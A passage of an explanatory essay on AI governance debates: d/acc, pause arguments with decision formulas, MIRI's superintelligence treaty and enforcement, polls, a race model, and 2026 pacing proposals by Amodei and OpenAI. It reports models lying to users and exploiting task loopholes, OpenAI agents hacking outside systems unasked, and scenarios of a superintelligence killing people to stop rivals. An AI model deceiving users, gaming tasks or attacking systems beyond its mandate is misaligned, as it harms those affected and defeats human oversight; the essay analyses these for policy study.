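| Cleaner indoor air | Slows the spread of airborne diseases, including new ones | Hardly at all |
| Open-source vaccines | Let many laboratories make a vaccine | An attacker could protect its own side before releasing a disease |
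| Software that finds security flaws | Owners can repair the flaws | Attackers can exploit them first |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact such as a person's age without revealing anything else | Let people identify themselves without exposing their private data | Criminals can also hide information |
| Community Notes, which lets users of X add context to misleading posts | Corrects false claims without a central censor | Organized groups could try to manipulate the ratings |

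A useful test of a defensive technology is whether it still protects people when the attacker has it too. Air filters do, but software that finds security flaws does so only if defenders use it first and then install the repairs, which hospitals and small companies are often slow to do. Whether a technology is defensive can also depend on who has it. Even a shield against nuclear missiles can make it safer for a country to attack, because the country no longer fears retaliation.

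AI is harder still, because the same model can design vaccines, repair software and break into computers. Giving everyone the model spreads power, as Buterin wants, but nobody can take the model back afterwards.

Buterin supports his optimism with cases such as smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, where people created a problem with one generation of technology and fixed it with the next. Critics reply that people had years to work on those problems but might get only one attempt with a superintelligence. Buterin himself treats superintelligence as an exception, so the objection mainly shows that defensive technology is not enough on its own.

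His update therefore adds two strategies for AI. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) summarizes them as legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a global "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%. Buterin would turn to the pause if liability seemed too weak, and had in mind a pause of a year or two. Large AI chips would need regular permission from international bodies to keep running.

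This is in tension with decentralization, because a few organizations could switch off most of the world's AI. Buterin answers that the permission would cover all the chips or none, so the organizations could not favour one user over another. That would limit one abuse of power, but they could still switch off all the chips together.

### Would a pause close the window?

A more recent argument for speed does not rely on the will of the universe or on faith in markets. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post of 30 November on LessWrong, reasons from how companies pay for AI:

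1. Two basic forces push AI forward: Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, and growing investment.
2. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of markets.
3. A pause would break the momentum and probably cause an AI winter, a long period without much funding or progress.
4. Restarting would be hard, since only Moore's law would remain.
5. Never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies".
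6. If people are ever going to build it, now may therefore be their best chance.

The first four steps are empirical. The fifth is mostly a value judgement, and it is not enough by itself, because a permanent stop could be terrible and still be too unlikely to justify going ahead.

Let r be the risk of extinction from going ahead now, s the lower risk after a pause, and n the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Count a future with a safe superintelligence as 1, extinction as 0, and a future without superintelligence as v. Going ahead is then worth 1 − r, and pausing is worth (1 − n)(1 − s) + nv. As long as v is less than 1 − s, pausing is better if

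n < (r − s)/(1 − s − v).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Even if a permanent stop were as bad as extinction (v = 0), pausing would be better as long as the chance of a permanent stop was below about 16%. If a world without superintelligence were half as good as one with it, the limit would rise to 33%. If the risk started at only 10% and a pause cut it to 5%, the limit with v = 0 would be about 5%, and wolajacy would have a much better case. Some opponents of a pause also expect safety research to stall without new models to study, which would leave s close to r and lower the limit further.

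This calculation assumes that delay itself does no harm, which is roughly right on the impersonal view. On the person-affecting view, restarting in fifty years would be almost as bad for most people alive today as never restarting. The argument is therefore strongest for those who care mainly about people already living.

The first premise leaves out better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms during a pause unless a ban covered that work too. Bostrom's worry about a sudden jump after a pause is almost the opposite of wolajacy's.

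Moore's law also makes "never" less likely. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a little over eight years of chip improvement would by itself make up for a tenfold fall in spending.

Investment would not have to collapse either. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company stops work on new capabilities but moves its staff to alignment and products. The company could still earn money from its existing models. Its investors might stay if they expected training to resume, though many invested for growth and would probably want to know when it would resume.

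Some setbacks to technologies have been temporary. AI funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. The US ban on strep A vaccine trials ended after about three decades. But nobody walked on the Moon for more than fifty years after 1972, although the technology had worked. AI seems more likely to restart after a halt, because it is already useful to businesses and armies, while the Moon landings earned very little money.

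Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of an extremely long stop, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares worrying about it to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. She adds that she may be missing something.

She may be overlooking that people could remember superintelligence and still never agree that it was safe. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that a pause would in practice be permanent, because nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved. But Decker also points out that people cannot prove they understand each other's words, and must settle for communication being "solved enough". Governments could end a pause by the same standard if they agreed on what counts as enough, preferably before the pause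 began.

The window argument also conflicts with the inevitability argument. Someone who fears that a pause would be permanent must think that people can stop AI. But if competition makes superintelligence unstoppable, as Mechanize's founders believe, the same competition should restart development after a pause.

### What each branch works on

E/acc's supporters want many independent developers, so they favour open models, which anyone can run and modify, and oppose licences and limits on training. They also want far more energy and computing power. Andreessen calls for a large expansion of nuclear fission, and for fusion when it is ready. He would eventually raise everyone's energy use to a thousand times the level of rich countries today. Verdon founded Extropic, which is developing chips that compute with random thermal noise.

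D/acc's supporters work on specific defences. The 2024 summit that ended with Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* covered protection against disease, secure cryptography, better ways for the public to judge what is true, decentralized AI, longer lives and physical resilience. The defences in biology are vaccines and clean air, and those in computing are software and hardware that are hard to break into.

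Supporters of both branches favour open-source software and distrust central control, so they can often work together. They would disagree about chips that stop working without international permission, which Buterin might support but effective accelerationists would oppose.

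## The campaign for an international ban on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky once wanted to hasten the singularity, but by 2022 he thought superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and saw little hope that people would agree not to build it. In 2023 he called on governments to stop its development. His institute, now called MIRI, has since drafted a treaty to do this. The Future of Life Institute has gathered tens of thousands of signatures for a prohibition, though neither organization asks for a permanent ban.

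### From "Death with Dignity" to a campaign

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but a colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the pessimism was real. He knew of no approach to alignment that seemed likely to work. He worried that people lose motivation when doubling the chance of survival takes it only "from 0% to 0%", so he suggested they try to raise humanity's log odds of survival.

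The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds adds the same amount, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who can only slightly raise a tiny chance therefore still has something to work for. In the post, Yudkowsky called it "ridiculous" to think that dying with dignity meant accepting certain death.

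The scale can mislead people who don't know how bad the situation is. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. Work that helps only in the grim case, by doubling the chance to 0.2%, gains one unit on the scale. Work that helps only in the hopeful case, by raising the chance to 60%, gains about 0.6 units, yet it adds a hundred times as much to the overall probability of survival. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from planning only for the hopeful cases because they were more comfortable. The temptation is real, but people can resist it by estimating the chances honestly. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same site, accepted his goal for the sake of argument but objected that his framing was demotivating. In poker, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one.

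At the time, Yudkowsky did not see a ban as a solution. In *AGI Ruin*, published that June, he argued that if powerful developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline, because weaker and weaker groups would become able to build the machine. *The Alignment Problem*, another writer's summary of his views, adds that humanity could not coordinate well enough to avoid building it.

By 2023 Yudkowsky was asking for that coordination, calling for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs in a Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He explained in an interview that he had heard ordinary people were more willing than his usual audience to consider not building the technology. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from the same year, he says of his two decades of work on alignment, "I consider myself to have failed."

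MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that the objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI had spent years on the mathematics of alignment, and its new technical governance team studied how governments could enforce a halt. The change makes sense if the old research was unlikely to succeed in time. But a halt would help solve alignment only if someone used the time to work on it, and MIRI was now giving that work a lower priority.

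### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title is a conditional claim. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), quotes the book as predicting extinction if people build superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be nearly certain of this prediction and still think humanity has a chance if people don't build it.

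In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the same case in five steps. Yudkowsky and Soares helped write the essay, which is separate from the book.

1. AI will not stop improving at the human level. In the board game Go, AIs went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
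3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. Governments can avert the catastrophe if they respond aggressively enough.

The third step follows from how companies make AI. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves better in training, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to find out what goals the model has or to set them by hand. The book compares this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Humans later invented sweeteners without calories. For the fourth step, Scher and colleagues describe two ways people could die. An AI might kill them to stop them from building a rival, or it might use up what they need to live while pursuing an unrelated goal.

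As evidence that training is imprecise, Scher and colleagues point out that existing models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. This supports the claim that a model's goals will differ somewhat from what its makers intended, but it is weaker evidence that the difference would be fatal. A superintelligence that cared about people imperfectly might govern them badly without killing them, while one that cared only about something resembling human happiness might replace them. Much of the disagreement over the book is about how closely a superintelligence's goals must match the intended ones for people to survive.

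### A long delay, then superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to have superintelligence eventually, because they expect enormous benefits from one that shares human values. They would first like people to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky has described his message to humanity as "back off and augment", rather than back off and find a clever theory. Vinge had also wanted to augment human intelligence, but Yudkowsky's aim is to produce researchers who might be able to solve alignment.

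One clear advantage of augmentation over asking AIs to do this research is that the researchers would start out with human motives. But enhanced people might become the sinister elite that Vinge feared. Augmentation could also take a long time. If the method were genetic, the children would have to grow up before they could help. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades.

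They argue against a short pause in which AIs solve alignment. Early systems might not be capable enough, and more capable ones might be too dangerous to trust. They acknowledge that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough. This judgement depends on how hard alignment is, and they accept that experts disagree about that.

### The 2025 statement and its supporters

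The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for much less detail than a treaty. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met:

- there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- there is "strong public buy-in".

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the campaign's launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories came from groups that rarely agree. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates.

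The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 prominent signatories that day, and the Future of Life Institute soon reported more than 15,000 signatures from the public and others. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the total above 50,000. By July 2026 the statement's site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A page on the institute's main site had shown 134,015 in June, but the lower total is safer to use.

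Some signatories want less than MIRI does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice it would act as a ban until someone could meet that requirement. The statement does not specify which body would decide when scientists agree, or whose public must consent. Those omissions made it easier for many people to sign, but governments would have to settle both points before writing a law.

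### What the polls asked

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. The pollster first told them that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It then gave examples and mentioned the enormous benefits that supporters expect and the extreme risks that critics fear.

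Of those surveyed, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed they could control it and make it safe. Another 16% had mixed views, and 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. About two-thirds of all respondents expected someone to develop it anyway.

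Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The other 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. The 95% therefore includes people who were unsure and people who would leave the matter to ordinary business, so the 64% is a better measure of support for the statement.

Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. The ban in these questions would have stopped systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

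| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Many voters evidently accept the campaign's condition but prefer to enforce it through safety standards. The question described standards that would stop AI from escaping human control, and people had no reason to doubt that these were available. MIRI thinks nobody knows how to write such standards for a superintelligence. A voter who came to agree with MIRI might choose the ban, but these polls do not test that.

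### What MIRI's draft treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues define a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce one, they propose capping the number of calculations a training run can use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs advance approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
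| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Forbidden |

The limits would prohibit a training run as large as that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and regulators could exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

To enforce the limits, governments would bring every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities within 120 days, though companies could still own their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so illegal training on a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring would be very slow.

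The treaty would also restrict research into better ways of building general AI. Scher and colleagues regard this as regrettable but necessary, because researchers have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that requires 10²⁴ operations now would require fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. A breakthrough could make this happen sooner. Limits on chips alone would therefore not remove the difficulty Yudkowsky raised in 2022, that joint restraint only postpones the deadline.

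### How governments would check compliance

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Their inspectors would have to approve each medium-sized training run at the site, and either country could refuse approval. A technical body would keep a list of permitted methods. In an emergency, it could immediately tighten the limits for up to thirty days.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000 H100 chips, and that police could trace smaller groups of chips through sales records and interviews with technicians. Checking research would be harder because it can be done without a large facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.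 That might uncover a large secret project, but a few researchers working quietly would be much harder to detect.

Members of the coalition would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that did not join. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take other steps to disrupt the work.

Scher and colleagues base much of this on arms control. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made countries scrap warships they already had. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, is a less comforting precedent. It probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on superintelligence could not tolerate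 one such failure.

### Would a rival defect?

The most common objection is that a country which stops will lose the lead to one that continues. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Scher and colleagues agree that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to examine when pausing would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to be first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if the other state wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

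Let r be the 15% risk, q the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and σ the uncertainty about who would win. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1,

and it does better to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

For two equally capable states (q = ½), the formulas give these thresholds for C:

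| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if their leaders think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, and both pause if they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, as in the middle case of Grace's game. In this middle range, two states could keep a moratorium going once they trusted each other to observe it, and the treaty's inspections would be most useful here.

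If one state is far ahead, the country behind becomes the obstacle to a pause. With a large enough lead, the leader can pause and still expect to win, so it gives up little by being careful, but its rival may see racing as its only chance. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning and the first row's other assumptions hold, the country behind will pause only if C is above about 3.9.

Roussel and colleagues show that self-interest does not always favour racing, but they say that the scope for a moratorium currently seems limited. They argue that leaders' fear of losing control is growing, and cite Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump has since revoked. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the policy they are studying.

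Pausing in the model is also more attractive than a long ban would be. A state that pauses continues toward superintelligence with perfect safety, and one of the two states eventually wins. Even if an equal rival races, it still has an 18% chance of coming first under the first row's assumptions. Under MIRI's treaty, nobody would win for decades, so leaders would also have to accept going without the benefits.

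### War and tyranny

Yudkowsky's 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* made enforcement the most controversial part of the campaign. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at an increased risk of nuclear war. Defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum stressed that he was proposing a policy for states, not calling for any particular attack. A treaty that threatens force also differs from private violence because governments would announce the rule beforehand and most countries would never face an attack.

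The threat is most believable against a small country. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting it continue. Scher and colleagues hope that gathering chips in known places will deter cheating, because the other side could disable them more easily. But this would also make each government's own data centres easier to attack, so it might hesitate to sign.

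The treaty could also give governments new power over their citizens, since they would track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to produce tyranny, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This reply is strongest for readers who think alignment may succeed. MIRI thinks it will probably fail, in which case nobody would control the superintelligence and the reason for the treaty would be to prevent extinction.

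If the research restrictions failed to stop algorithms from improving, the treaty would become more intrusive, because governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor home computers. They suggest that narrow powers, openness and oversight by several countries would limit abuse. But the draft gives the executive council only two initial members, the United States and China, so most of the world would be subject to rules it could not change.

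### Would the ban ever end?

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once:

- alignment researchers had succeeded at related problems for years;
- experts agreed that the methods would work on a superintelligence;
- governments could prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- an international project was ready to proceed carefully under global monitoring.

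They leave the details open. Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power, and each further condition would lengthen the halt. Under the draft, the executive council can act only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a decision to relax the rules. The Future of Life Institute's second condition could also prolong the halt, because 30% of respondents to its poll said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

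One objection to a halt of several decades is Bostrom's reply that everyone alive today will die without superintelligence anyway. A halt could also end too early. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might fear a secret project so much that they abandon the treaty and build a superintelligence themselves. Agreeing on clear tests at the start would make the halt less likely to last too long or end too soon.

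### Does the case need near-certainty?

Yudkowsky is far more confident of disaster than most experts. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from AI that surpasses humans at every task. Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying he thinks the risk is above 50%, although he would recommend 10% as a reasonable figure for governments. Even within MIRI, estimates from the five researchers who answered a 2021 survey ranged from 66% to 98%.

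Nobody can check these estimates against past superintelligences. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the book's argument to test a method for judging whether decision-makers understand a risk well enough. They observe that engineers can support a safety argument with measurements of the system itself where uncertainty is low, but may have only structural and theoretical arguments where it is very high. The book's case is theoretical. It could still be right, but its steps do not justify near-certainty unless each is almost certain. If each of the first four steps has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the probability that all four are true is about 66%.

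Scher and colleagues therefore give an argument that does not depend on the book's claim that extinction is almost certain. They argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries over risks hundreds of times smaller. This is a good reason to accept large sacrifices for safety, but it does not by itself show that a halt of several decades is better than a shorter pause or strict licensing. The treaty's own dangers also count for more if the chance of extinction without it is 10% than if extinction is almost certain.

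### The campaign in late 2026

The campaigners renewed their appeals in September 2026, when several AI researchers and executives were publicly warning of extinction. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) urged people to act on the warning signs at once. The news outlet Zeteo published his essay alongside one by a sceptic, Paris Marx. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argued that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

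That month, world leaders at the United Nations called for the superintelligence race to be reined in. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their proposals for pacing and coordination but said that the situation required practical solutions. Neither the United States nor China had agreed to a ban by December.

The institute has broadened its campaign beyond superintelligence. In February 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar effort to win US state and federal AI safety laws. In March it published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), together with a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. These measures can attract people who doubt that superintelligence is close or that it would kill them.

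MIRI's plan also allows for gradual progress. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a full treaty does not exist, and propose that countries start by sharing information and building trust. Meanwhile, engineers could develop chips that report how people are using them, which might take two to five years and could reduce the need for inspectors. But chips are spreading and algorithms are improving, so a treaty that would work if governments adopted it soon might not work later.

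## The 2026 proposals to slow down without stopping

In autumn 2026 the heads of the two leading AI companies asked for limits on their own industry. They proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. They did not want the ban that MIRI and the Future of Life Institute were campaigning for.

Some of their staff had already called for government support of an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, in an open letter that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other companies behind the July appeal. Anthropic had decided in June that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough, because AI was accelerating too quickly.

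### Why Amodei thought the time had come

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and he feared that this process, if left unchecked, would advance beyond people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little harm, but he worried that within 6–12 months a more capable group with the same faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

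Outside researchers later found some support for the first reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied its internal data. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

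Amodei still thinks that a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, would have made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how alignment succeeds and fails. If a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom draws much the same conclusion from his timing model, which favors moving quickly until there is a system worth studying and then taking more time.

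This explains why time is more useful now, but governments could still have used it in 2023 to train inspectors and write laws, neither of which requires a model that can deceive people. The reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown forever, because researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Amodei avoids that result by asking for the time to come before models become critically dangerous, so someone has to know roughly when that will be.

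His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements raise legal problems.
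3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Much depends on the third step because Amodei wants an extra year or two, but says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies alone slowed down by a year, they could lose their whole lead. He wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of AI chips, which should make the lead last longer. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) adds that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because American ones made their models harder to copy. It is uncertain whether these measures could extend a lead of 6–12 months to two years.

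### The White House Accord and Beijing's reaction

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because Donald Trump ordered the federal government that same day to call AI in general "Super Intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

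Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". It therefore supports part of Amodei's first step but does little to slow anyone down. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

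Basu notes that on the day self-policing was introduced, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board might have taken the warnings more seriously, but someone would have had to tell it about them.

Goertzel reports that Beijing had already rejected the call in Amodei's essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook" dressed up as safety. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips, which could look to China like a request to stay behind. But the two governments can cooperate on narrower matters without settling that dispute. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

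### What Amodei wants the law to require

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, outlines American legislation based on five principles.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks of the models they release commercially |
| Testing and auditing | Require rigorous tests by government agencies or organizations they license |
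| Embedded evaluators | Place independent evaluators inside companies, with the access of employees |
| Speed limit | Make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Block training or deployment past certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match |

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data, and nobody objects. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should allow it. The proposed rule, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities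 from helping to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

The fifth principle would work more like a licence than like MIRI's treaty. The treaty would cap the size of training runs for everyone, probably for decades, while Amodei's law would let a company cross a threshold as soon as its safeguards were good enough. The most important part of the law would therefore be the standard those safeguards had to meet.

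Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him describing a federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling". Companies would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed every rule.

Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic needed time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The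 company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

### How much time would the waits add?

Häggström gives the simplest estimate. If six more generations of models separate the present from the point of no return, six waits of 14 days add 84 days. The same sum for other numbers of generations, and for the waits Amodei proposes for the law, gives:

| Wait after each new model | 3 generations | 6 generations | 10 generations |
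|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days | 84 days | 140 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 360 days | 600 days |
| 90 days | 270 days | 540 days | 900 days |

These totals are too high, because research continues during a wait. Researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their work s times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of w days they get as much done as the new model would have let them do in w/s days, so the wait sets them back by

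w × (1 − 1/s) days.

If each model doubles the speed of research, each wait delays research by half its length. Six 14-day waits then add 42 days, and six 90-day waits add 270. If each model speeds up research by a quarter, the totals fall to about 17 and 108 days.

Amodei wanted to gain an extra year or two. Over six generations of models, waiting 61 days before each one would add a year if all research stopped during the waits. If research continued with the old model, and each new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would have to last about 122 days to add a year. The waits he proposes to require by law could therefore come close to his aim, especially if the agency lengthened them, but Anthropic's own experiment could not.

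The waits do more to prevent a sudden explosion. If a model cannot help to build its successor for 90 days, at most about four generations can build on one another in a year, however fast the machines work. A 14-day wait raises the limit to 26, which would hardly slow anyone down today. A company might avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant, so the agency would have to judge several small steps together.

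The safety gained from the extra time depends on how productive the research is. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, 84 extra days would remove about 2% of the risk and 540 days about 14%. If it removes half each year, the figures are about 15% and 64%. Amodei's claim that current models are a gold mine for researchers therefore matters as much to his case as the length of the wait.

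### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman published their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Their two principles are that companies should agree on evolving limits to this capability gap and should show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold.

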